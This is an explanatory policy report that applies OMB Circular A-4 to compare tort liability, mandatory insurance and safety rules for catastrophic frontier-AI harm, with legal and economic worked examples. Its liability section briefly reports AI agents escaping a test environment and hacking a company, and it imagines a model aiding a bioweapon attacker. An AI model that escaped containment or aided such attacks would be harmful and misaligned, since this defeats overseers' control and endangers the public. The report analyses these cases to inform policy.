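# Comparing tort liability and mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI harm under OMB Circular A-4

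## What Circular A-4 asks of an agency, and where liability and insurance fit

Circular A-4 is guidance for US federal agencies on regulatory analysis, in which an agency estimates the costs and benefits of a major rule and compares it with other policies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issued it in September 2003. Agencies have applied it to rules on air pollution, vehicle safety, food labelling and many other subjects.

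An analyst can use the same method to compare two policies towards frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under tort liability, people whom an AI system has injured sue the developer for damages. Under a financial responsibility requirement, a developer has to show beforehand, by insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets, that it could pay damages up to a set amount. The comparison covers catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or many billions of dollars in losses to outsiders. The two policies overlap. Liability insurance pays out only when the insured firm owes somebody damages, so an insurance mandate presupposes some liability. In practice, the analyst is mostly comparing liability alone with liability plus proof of funds.

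### Who writes an analysis, and what goes into it

An agency's duty to assess the costs and benefits of its rules comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which remains in effect. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 had already combined White House review of rules with cost-benefit analysis, as Shapiro (2025) recounts in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. An agency must send its significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews regulations. For the largest rules, it must also send a full assessment of costs, benefits and alternatives.

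A rule falls into that top class if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or would materially harm a sector, competition, jobs, the environment, or public health or safety. A 2023 order had raised the figure to $200 million, but OIRA's list of *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows that it was using $100 million again in July 2026. An insurance mandate could reach that threshold if just five developers each paid $20 million a year for cover.

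Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were largely outside this system until President Trump brought them in with Executive Order 14215 in February 2025. Congress and the state legislatures remain outside it, which matters a good deal for liability because most tort law is state law. A federal agency can sometimes displace that law but cannot rewrite it wholesale, so its analysts will often evaluate liability options that someone else would have to enact. When the law bars an agency from choosing the best option, OMB says the agency should identify the legal constraint and estimate its cost to society, partly to inform Congress.

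An analysis covers the need for the rule, the alternatives to it, and the costs and benefits of each. The agency usually establishes need by pointing to a market failure. The obvious candidate for AI is an externality, a cost that falls on people with no part in the transaction. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the developer and its customers bear little of the loss, so they have little reason to spend money preventing it.

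A market failure does not by itself justify a federal rule. OMB tells agencies to consider other remedies first, and the 2003 text lists antitrust enforcement, "consumer-initiated litigation in the product liability system, or administrative compensation systems". The federal programme that pays people injured by vaccines is one such compensation system. The wording suits ordinary product cases better than catastrophes, since most victims of a large AI accident would not have been the developer's consumers. But the principle still applies, so an agency that wants to regulate has to explain why lawsuits would not be enough.

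OMB also includes liability among the alternatives an agency should examine once it has decided to act. Its list of market-oriented approaches includes "changes in liability or property rights", policies that alter the incentives of insurers and the insured, and "required bonds, insurance or warranties". Liability therefore has two separate roles in the analysis. Existing liability is part of the baseline and may be a reason not to act, while a new liability rule is an intervention that the agency should evaluate in the same way as an insurance mandate.

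OMB normally expects an agency to analyse at least three versions of a policy: the preferred one, a stricter one and a looser one. For an insurance mandate, these might be required cover of $1 billion, $5 billion and $250 million. Comparing the preferred amount only with having no mandate would leave out most of the information a decision-maker needs.

### Which text is in force, and what has changed around it

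The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force as of December 2026, though a revision briefly replaced it. OMB issued that revision in November 2023 after public comment and peer review. The economist Joseph Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that he supported updating the circular to reflect newer scholarship, though with caveats. The revision lowered the discount rate and gave more attention to who gains and who loses. Shapiro judges that its changes generally made analyses more favourable to regulation.

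On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the earlier text of Circular A-4 reinstated, in section 6(b) of Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB carried this out on 12 February with memorandum M-25-15. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, contains no later memorandum on the circular. OIRA issued guidance in July 2026, but it concerns public participation in OIRA's reviews (Petersen, 2026, *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*). A template with a default discount rate of 2% follows the withdrawn version of the circular.

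The same executive order added a second test, which is probably a bigger obstacle to a new AI rule than the circular. An agency that proposes a regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs with savings from old rules. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, had to be well below zero. From 2026, OMB's director gives each agency a cost allowance for the year. None of these requirements takes benefits into account. If an insurance mandate cost $150 million a year and prevented $1 billion a year in expected harm, a Circular A-4 analysis would show a net benefit of $850 million a year, but the agency would still have to find $150 million of savings elsewhere.

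The order excludes regulations issued with respect to a national security or homeland security function, OMB's director can exempt others, and the limits do not apply where a statute requires the rule. An agency might argue that a frontier AI rule belongs to national security, though it is unclear whether OMB would agree. If Congress changed the liability rules, there would be no agency regulation to offset. The budget test therefore favours liability over an agency-made insurance mandate, regardless of which reduces more harm.

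The October 2025 memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face. The ordinary period is 90 days. In the memorandum, acting OIRA administrator Jeffrey Clark complained of the "ossification" of rulemaking (quoted in The Regulatory Review, *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025). Agencies may also presume that a repeal does not trigger several consultation requirements, and may count gains in private freedom as a benefit even when they cannot quantify those gains.

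Shapiro reads this as telling OIRA to ignore good analysis when it shows that deregulation is costly. The memorandum does not go that far on method. Clark tells agencies not to avoid numbers where they are possible, and says that a rule on pesticide disposal demands them while a rule on the American flag on wine labels does not. Shapiro's point about time is stronger, because four weeks is very little time to check a complicated analysis.

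A new AI insurance mandate would go through the ordinary review, but a later repeal would go through the quick one. OIRA also tells agencies that they can repeal a rule without public comment if it relies on an ambiguous statute to settle a question of vast economic significance. If an agency based an AI insurance requirement on a general grant of authority, its future leaders could easily remove it.

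### The terms of the evaluation

Four terms do most of the sorting.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agency's best assessment of the world without the new rule | Developers already face lawsuits under state law, and some buy insurance unprompted |
| Cost | The value of whatever people give up because of the rule | Engineers spend an extra month testing a model |
| Benefit | The value of the improvements, measured by what people would pay for them | Fewer expected deaths from AI-assisted attacks |
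| Transfer | A payment that moves money between parties without using up resources | A developer pays $1 million in damages to a victim |

The baseline determines which costs and benefits an agency can attribute to a rule. If the threat of lawsuits already leads a developer to spend $40 million a year on safety testing, and an insurance mandate would raise that to $50 million, the agency counts only the additional $10 million as a cost of the mandate and only the resulting reduction in risk as a benefit. Setting the baseline too high or too low can reverse the result of the analysis.

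Under Circular A-4, compensation paid to the victims of a catastrophe is a transfer, so it adds nothing to net benefits. The agency reports it separately, with the other effects on who gains and who loses. This can be hard to accept at first, because many people see compensation as the main point of both liability and insurance. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center object to this feature in an essay on tax and benefit programmes, which Speck (2026) excerpts in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*. They argue that such an analysis sets aside the transfers that are the reason for the rules. Their objection has some force for compensation too, but less for deterrence, because preventing an accident saves lives and property, which count in full. Premiums mix transfers with real costs, so they need more careful treatment than a one-line definition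 can give.

Because costs and benefits arrive in different years, agencies convert them to present values. They divide an amount due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. The 2003 text calls for two inflation-adjusted rates. The 3% rate approximates how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and the 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment that a rule might displace. Averting a $1 billion loss ten years from now is worth $744 million today at 3% and $508 million at 7%. If the loss is thirty years away, the figures fall to $412 million and $131 million. For AI accidents that might happen within a few years, the choice of rate will usually matter much less than the guess at how likely they are.

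The 7% rate comes from Circular A-94, OMB's companion guidance on federal programmes. OMB director Russell Vought restored the 1992 version of that circular in April 2025, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). OMB also publishes a separate set of rates under the circular each year, most recently in March 2026. Those rates are for cost-effectiveness studies, lease-or-buy decisions and similar analyses, and an analyst should not substitute them for the 3% and 7% rates.

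Break-even analysis is the natural tool when nobody can estimate a rule's benefit directly. The agency calculates how large the benefit would have to be to equal the rule's cost. For example, a mandate that costs $200 million a year and is aimed at an accident that would do $100 billion of harm breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of the accident by 0.2 percentage points, since 0.002 × $100 billion is $200 million. The analyst then has to judge whether such a reduction is credible. If the chance without the rule was only 0.1% a year, a reduction that large is impossible, and the mandate would have to prevent other harms as well to break even.

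OMB requires more analysis of uncertainty when the stakes are higher. An agency should always disclose its main assumptions and show how the answer changes when they do, for example by running the accident above at $10 billion and at $500 billion. For rules with annual effects over $1 billion, it must also carry out a formal quantitative analysis, with probability distributions for the important inputs. If scientific uncertainty is too deep for that, the agency may describe separate scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. An analysis of catastrophic AI harm may well need to take this approach.

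Under Circular A-4, agencies should generally assume that society is risk neutral, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more than $100 million to eliminate that risk, which is much of why insurance exists. An agency may depart from the assumption if it explains why, and for catastrophes there is a good case for at least showing results both with and without it.

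### Acting before harm or paying after it

An analyst can't tell from these definitions which policy is likely to work better. The standard treatment of that question is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell uses "regulation" to mean that an official tells firms what precautions to take before any harm occurs. Liability applies after harm occurs and leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. A firm that expected to pay for all the harm it did would spend $1 million on testing whenever that lowered expected harm by more than $1 million, even if no official required it. Shavell names four considerations that affect whether firms would behave this way in practice.

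Two of these considerations, information and administrative cost, usually favour liability. Firms tend to know more than regulators about the risks of their own activities and the cost of reducing them, and a poorly informed regulator will set some standards too high and others too low. Frontier developers know their own models best, but their advantage is less secure than a trucking company's because a government may hold classified information about biological or cyber threats and can compare results that developers do not share with each other. Liability also involves paying for courts and lawyers only after harm has occurred, whereas regulation requires paying inspectors every year. For a rare accident that saving could be substantial, even if litigation after a catastrophe would be extremely expensive.

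But firms' limited ability to pay weakens the case for liability. A firm with $10 billion in assets cannot lose $100 billion, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to take care (economists call such a firm judgment-proof). A firm may also escape suit because victims are scattered, the damage takes years to appear, or nobody can show whose product caused it. If successful claims cover only half the harm, a firm that causes $2 billion in harm will behave as though it had caused $1 billion. AI developers can often blame a criminal or careless user in court. Both problems get worse as the harm gets larger and more unusual, so Shavell's reasoning gives less support to relying on liability alone for catastrophes than for everyday accidents.

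Shavell favoured using liability and regulation together where neither was adequate alone. Mandatory insurance combines the two. The developer must buy cover before any harm occurs, but the government need not decide which precautions are worth taking, because the insurer can reward them with lower premiums if it is able to judge them. Insurance helps ensure that the developer can pay for harm, up to the policy limit, but it does not help a victim who cannot prove which model caused the damage. It also relies on insurers to assess the risk, though they may understand a frontier model less well than the company that trained it, and it adds an annual administrative cost.

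As of December 2026, no federal agency appears to have published a Circular A-4 analysis of liability or insurance for frontier developers. A Commerce Department proposal of September 2024 probably came closest to regulating them directly. It would have required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. The proposal included an estimate of the hours firms would spend on paperwork, but no figure for the catastrophes it would avert.

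## Describing current law and defining the options to compare

Congress has not passed a statute on AI liability, but tort law, mostly made by judges, gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. To estimate how much this duty already deters frontier developers, an analyst has to predict how courts would handle a case about catastrophic AI harm, which no court appears to have decided yet.

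### How a lawsuit over an AI-assisted attack might go

Suppose a man with some training in biology keeps failing to make a pathogen until a developer's AI model helps him correct his mistakes. He releases the pathogen in a city and 2,000 people die. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

The families' most obvious claim is negligence, under which the developer pays only if it took too little care. A jury would hear what the developer tested before release and which safeguards it installed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and that breach of a safety statute can be conclusive. The families would have a good case if the developer skipped the biological tests its rivals run, but a poor one if it ran every test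 and a skilled user got around its safeguards anyway.

Product liability might be an easier route for the families, since parts of it are strict in many states. They would argue that the model had a defective design. But courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one. A federal court in Florida did let a product claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over the suicide of a boy who had used a chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court allowed the claim because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the app expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

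The families could also argue that building frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a populated area, and so is subject to strict liability. Courts consider the size of the risk, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. It helps the families that only a few firms train these models and that the possible harm is very large. But judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also usually refuse to apply the doctrine to a maker once a dangerous object has left its control, and they may see a model that customers are using as such an object. I expect few courts would accept this claim.

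Whatever the claim, the families must also prove causation, meaning that the deaths would not have happened without the model. Suppose experts agree that the attacker had a 10% chance of success with the model and a 6% chance without it. Given that he succeeded, the chance that he needed the model is (10 − 6) / 10, or 40%. Civil plaintiffs must show that causation is more likely than not, so the families could not prove it with these figures alone. If his chance without the model was 2%, the result is 80% and they could. Statistics alone are therefore enough only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Chat logs that show where he was stuck would be better evidence, but a developer whose model runs on users' own computers may have no logs. The developer can also argue that a rival's model would have given the same help.

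The biggest uncertainty is probably how courts would treat the attacker's crime. Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime by someone else broke the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the victim's harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend toward asking whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. Frontier developers publish warnings about biological misuse, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some judges use it to reject claims they think it would be bad policy to allow. Courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings partly on such policy grounds, though states have differed a good deal. Congress gave gun makers statutory protection in 2005, but AI developers have no equivalent. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators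 that existing law will not sufficiently deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

Even if the families win on all of this, a judge may limit the award because such large liability seems unfair or impossible to bound. The case could also take years or even decades. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, which leaves no precedent for the next case, so an analyst will not have a body of decided cases from which to calculate the odds.

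Negligence is easier to argue when no criminal user stands between the developer and the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads worldwide. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an agent causes harm after release, though, the developer and the business using it can blame each other. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays.

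Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main federal hacking law requires intent, which perhaps no one had. Negligence does not require intent, so tort law leaves fewer cases in which no one is liable. Those that remain are cases where the developer and the user both took reasonable care, and strict liability would cover them.

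### The federal position in autumn 2026

The Trump administration would rather rely on this body of law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, agrees. Bessent has also refused to give developers a liability waiver. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) reports a television interview in which he accused the laboratories of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", and called that bad business for the American people.

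An analyst can infer from this that a federal waiver is unlikely for now, but not that existing liability works. If courts would reject most claims like the families' in the example, refusing a waiver preserves a fairly weak threat of liability.

Some federal actions could still change the baseline. On 29 September, six companies signed voluntary commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes these as a continuation of self-regulation. Victims cannot sue to enforce the commitments, but if the audits become normal practice, a plaintiff could argue that a developer that skipped them was careless. In November, a White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost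 Incident Reporting*. That recommendation concerns penalties from agencies, not victims' lawsuits.

The most complete of several liability bills proposed in Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced as *S. 2937* (2025). It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, classes of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, including one that becomes dangerous through foreseeable misuse. The families in the example could use that provision, but they would have to prove a defect. If the developer were insolvent, they could sue a business that had deployed the model. The bill does not cap damages or require insurance.

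Hawley's newer bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. This is a fault standard, and it would not help victims of a pathogen. Representative Lori Trahan's discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make suits by third parties easier. Whether it would cover a chatbot that only advised a murderer would depend on how the final text defined an agent's harm.

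At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm defended the common law as flexible enough for new situations but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). These positions are compatible because judges can adapt negligence to AI but will do so case by case, while Congress could settle the fault standard before a catastrophe.

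Developers have mostly asked for something other than liability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks in four areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. He compares this with aviation regulation. His list does not include liability or insurance. Tech Times' *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill that would confine government action to imminent catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which does not identify a particular policy. The administration thus prefers liability to rules, while at least one leading developer is asking for rules. Neither preference is much evidence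 about net benefits, but both give an analyst reason to include a safety rule in the comparison.

### Whether state AI laws let victims sue

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specifically regulate frontier AI, but neither gives victims a right to sue. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general enforces each law through civil penalties. SB 53 does let employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also appears to rely on the state for enforcement.

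These laws can still help victims who sue under ordinary tort law. If a developer's published framework promises to test every model for biological risk and the company releases one untested, victims could show the jury the framework as evidence. They might also argue that breaking the statute was itself negligent, though the developer would reply that the legislature wrote a disclosure law that does not provide for compensation.

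MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills before legislatures in Illinois, New York and other states that would treat AI systems as products. Some proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. A law that protected these companies would weaken baseline liability in that state, because a developer that followed the approved practices could owe less after causing a catastrophe.

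Congress might also displace some state law. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive such a bar because it applies to everyone, but a state law that imposed strict liability on frontier developers or required them to carry insurance might not. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, so that draft could strengthen liability in some respects and weaken it in others.

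The baseline should include enacted laws, such as the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, but not pending bills. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would change the result, OMB tells agencies to consider measuring costs and benefits against each. A second baseline that assumes the AI LEAD Act is in force would be sensible if Congress looked close to passing it.

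### Who could adopt each option

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a regulation cannot create a private right to sue that Congress has not created. An agency therefore could not impose strict liability on developers by rule. Congress or a state legislature could impose it. A state's courts could also do so, though more slowly, by deciding that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous.

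An agency that wanted to require insurance would need a statute too. The Federal Aviation Administration requires companies that launch rockets to carry liability insurance because Congress directed it to. No comparable statute exists for AI. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, a much narrower power than requiring billions of dollars of cover. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, and Ohm told senators that this power could help hold AI companies accountable. To require insurance, the commission would have to argue that developing AI without enough of it is an unfair practice. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has demanded clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to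 an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Both changes would make an insurance mandate under a general power easy to challenge.

Federal agencies can require contractors to carry insurance, so they could include this requirement in contracts for AI models. This route is narrower because a developer could avoid the requirement by not selling to the government.

An industry pool would in practice need federal legislation, because it would have to collect money from developers in several states after an accident that only one developer caused. States already regulate insurers and could require insurance on their own.

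When an agency has no power to adopt an option, OMB instructs it to estimate the cost of that legal constraint, which is the difference in net benefits between that option and the one the agency can lawfully adopt. Suppose an agency can lawfully require only incident reports, with a net benefit of $120 million a year, and estimates that an insurance mandate would have a net benefit of $300 million a year. The constraint costs $180 million a year, and the agency publishes that figure alongside the reporting rule it adopts.

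If Congress then passed the mandate and told the agency to write the details, the choice of baseline would matter again, because the agency's rule might appear to do almost nothing compared with a world in which the statute already applied. OMB tells agencies to use a pre-statute baseline when a rule largely restates requirements that would take effect anyway, so that the analysis shows the effects of the whole policy.

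### Four options and a comparator

"Strict liability" and "mandatory insurance" are too vague to score. A $250 million mandate that a developer can meet through its own subsidiary is very different from a $5 billion mandate that requires an outside insurer. The table therefore specifies the terms of each option. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and an analyst would vary them.

| Term | Current tort law | Federal strict liability | Strict liability with mandatory cover | Strict liability with an industry pool | Safety rule (comparator) |
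|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Which harms | Mainly injury and property damage, of any size | Injury and property damage in a catastrophic incident | Same as strict liability | Same as strict liability | Risk of a catastrophic incident |
| Fault standard | Mostly negligence | None: victims prove only that the model caused the harm | Same as strict liability | Same as strict liability | Fines for breaking the rule; tort law unchanged |
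| Crimes by users | Courts decide case by case | Developer remains liable | Developer remains liable | Developer remains liable | Rule requires safeguards against them |
| Cap on liability | No general cap; some states limit certain damages | None | None | None; a variant caps it at the pool's total | Not applicable |
| Proof of funds | None | None | $1 billion per developer, by insurance, bond, letter of credit or outside guarantee | The same $1 billion, plus up to $2 billion from every developer after an accident | None |
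| Excluded insurers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Any that the developer or its owners control | Any that the developer or its owners control | Not applicable |

SB 53 supplies workable definitions for the first two rows. It treats a company as a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Any such threshold looks arbitrary in cases close to it, and Tech Times reports that critics of Anthropic's draft bill accused it of letting technology firms set acceptable body counts. In this comparison, the threshold determines only which law applies, and victims of a smaller accident could still sue under current tort law.

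The table leaves out purely financial losses, which keeps the options comparable but omits much of the harm from an attack on banks or the power grid. Under current law, a shop that loses a week's sales because a cyberattack cut off its electricity usually cannot recover the loss from a careless third party unless the attack also damaged its property. The AI LEAD Act would cover financial injury. The benefit estimate should still count real economic losses that a policy prevents, whether or not a victim could sue over them.

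Each column changes one thing from the column before it, so that each comparison isolates a single effect. The difference between current tort law and federal strict liability shows the effect of the new liability standard. Adding mandatory cover shows the effect of requiring proof of funds, and replacing that cover with a pool shows the effect of making developers pay for each other's accidents. An analyst who compared mandatory cover directly with current law would attribute the effects of strict liability to the insurance requirement. With five developers, the pool would provide $11 billion for one accident, with $1 billion from the responsible company's cover and $10 billion from the later payments. Other designs, such as Weil's proposal for punitive damages, would be variants of the strict liability column.

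The safety rule requires a stated level of care regardless of what a developer expects to pay in court. A simple version would require every covered model to pass independent tests for biological and cyber misuse before release, much as Amodei proposes. The rule belongs in the comparison because liability and insurance reduce harm only by changing what developers do. If a rule can achieve the same testing at lower cost, an insurance mandate needs another justification, such as the government's poor knowledge of which tests are worth running.

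### Two ways to get the baseline wrong

An analysis overstates a new rule's benefits if it credits the rule with deterrence that current law already provides. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and its annual probability is 0.30% with no liability, 0.25% under current tort law, and 0.22% with an insurance mandate that adds $40 million a year in costs. Compared with current law, the mandate lowers the probability by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth $30 million a year, so its costs exceed its benefits by $10 million a year. An analyst who compares the mandate with no liability would count a reduction of 0.08 points, worth $80 million a year, and report a net benefit of $40 million.

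This mistake is easy to make because people often call AI unregulated and can confuse the estimated risk of a model without safeguards with the current risk. All of developers' current safety work belongs in the baseline, whether it comes from fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation, state law or their staff's convictions.

The opposite mistake is to assume that courts will always find a careless developer liable. Suppose a developer that could pay in full faces a 1% annual chance of a smaller accident, one causing $2 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $10 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth buying. If liability were certain, the developer would buy it anyway, and a new liability rule would add nothing.

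Legal uncertainty lowers the damages the developer expects to pay. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a court lets the families sue over a stranger's crime, a 50% chance that a jury then finds the developer careless for omitting the safeguard, and a 50% chance that the families can prove causation. The combined probability is 15%, so the developer's expected damages are 15% of $20 million, or $3 million a year. Even if the safeguard removed all risk of a negligence verdict, it would save the developer only $3 million and cost $4 million, so the developer does not buy it.

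Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether the developer took enough care, but that may not be enough to make it buy the safeguard. If courts could still reject claims over a stranger's crime, the chance of liability would be 30%. The developer would remain liable for accidents the safeguard failed to prevent, so it would save 30% of $10 million, again $3 million. If the statute also made developers liable for users' crimes, as in the table, the chance would rise to 50% and the saving to $5 million. The developer would then buy the safeguard, producing a net benefit of $6 million a year before legal costs.

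In this example, current negligence law already gives the developer enough reason to adopt the safeguard if the chance of being held liable for omitting it is above 20%, because adopting it would then save the developer more than its $4 million cost. The strict liability statute is worth $6 million a year if that chance is 15% and nothing if it is 25%. There are too few cases to tell which percentage is right, so an analyst should report both results.

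## Estimating how far liability deters a firm that could not pay for the harm

The developer in the last example could pay for the accident it risked, so only legal uncertainty weakened its reason to take care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how a firm behaves when the harm exceeds its assets. An analyst can use the model to estimate roughly, from a firm's finances, how much care the threat of damages will lead it to take.

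### Shavell's model

A risky activity costs society whatever the firm spends on care, plus the harm from accidents that happen anyway. Society wants the level of care that minimises the total:

x + p(x)H

Here x is the firm's yearly spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident that year, and H is the harm an accident would do. As x rises, p(x) falls, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The expected harm is p(x) times H, so the firm should spend on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm.

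Under strict liability, a firm with assets A minimises something slightly different:

x + p(x)min(A, H)

A firm with assets A that is liable for harm H pays min(A, H), the smaller of the two amounts. If its assets exceed H, it pays for all the harm, and its interests match society's. If its assets are less than H, it loses only A, however bad the accident. Each dollar spent on care then saves the firm less than it saves everyone else, so the firm spends too little on care.

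The 1986 article covers both risk-averse and risk-neutral people, so its equations look more complicated. The short formula above is the risk-neutral case, which appears in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Both versions treat care as effort, not cash. If care costs cash, it is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy the money would have gone to victims anyway, but the difference is too small to matter when the yearly risk is 1% or less.

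Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only the $100 million. An AI developer could decide to train or release a model for the same reason.

### A worked case

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of harm, and its probability in a given year is

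p(x) = 0.01·exp(−x/0.5)

with x in billions of dollars a year. A developer that takes no care runs a 1% risk, and each additional $0.5 billion of care divides the risk by about 2.7. Nobody has measured such a function for AI, so these numbers only show how the model works.

The developer's exposure, E, is the most it could lose from the accident, in billions of dollars. The developer's total cost is lowest where 0.02·E·exp(−x/0.5) = 1, which gives x = 0.5·ln(E/50), where ln is the natural logarithm. If E is below 50, the formula gives a negative number and the developer spends nothing.

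| Exposure ($ billion) | Care ($ billion a year) | Yearly risk | Care plus expected harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1% | 10.00 |
| 50 | 0 | 1% | 10.00 |
| 130 | 0.48 | 0.38% | 4.32 |
| 210 | 0.72 | 0.24% | 3.10 |
| 500 | 1.15 | 0.10% | 2.15 |
| 1,000 (full harm) | 1.50 | 0.05% | 2.00 |

The $50 billion threshold comes from the return on the first $1 million spent on care. That spending lowers the yearly probability of harm by 0.002 percentage points, which reduces society's expected harm by $20 million. It reduces the expected liability of a developer with $50 billion by $1 million, so that developer only breaks even. A developer with $20 billion would save only $400,000, so it would not spend the $1 million.

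Most of the gain comes well before exposure reaches the full harm. Raising exposure from $20 billion to $130 billion saves society $5.7 billion a year, while raising it from $500 billion to $1,000 billion saves only $0.15 billion a year. Above the threshold, halving exposure doubles the risk under this function.

Decisions about whether to release a model also go wrong. A developer with $20 billion expects the catastrophe to cost it $0.2 billion a year, so it would release a model that earned it $0.3 billion a year, even though the public would bear $10 billion a year in expected harm. With full exposure, the developer would need to earn $2 billion a year for release to be worthwhile.

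The threshold depends heavily on the assumed function. If the risk without care were 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would rise to $500 billion, because care would have less risk to remove. Shavell (2005) assumes that the first spending on care is extremely effective, so every firm with any assets takes some. One function of that kind is p(x) = 0.01·exp(−√(x/0.1)). With it, a developer with exposure of $20 billion spends $32 million on care and leaves a 0.57% risk. Exposure of $130 billion leads to $219 million and 0.23%, and full exposure to $818 million and 0.06%. Poorer developers still take too little care, but they all take some. An analyst should run at least two functions with different shapes, because the finding that liability does nothing below $50 billion depends on the shape of the first function above.

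These figures all assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care courts demand owes nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive than strict liability, where care only lowers the odds of having to pay. Shavell proves that under negligence a firm will start to take full care while its assets are still below the harm. In the worked case, it does so once its assets reach about $368 billion. With the same assets under strict liability, it would spend only $1.0 billion on care.

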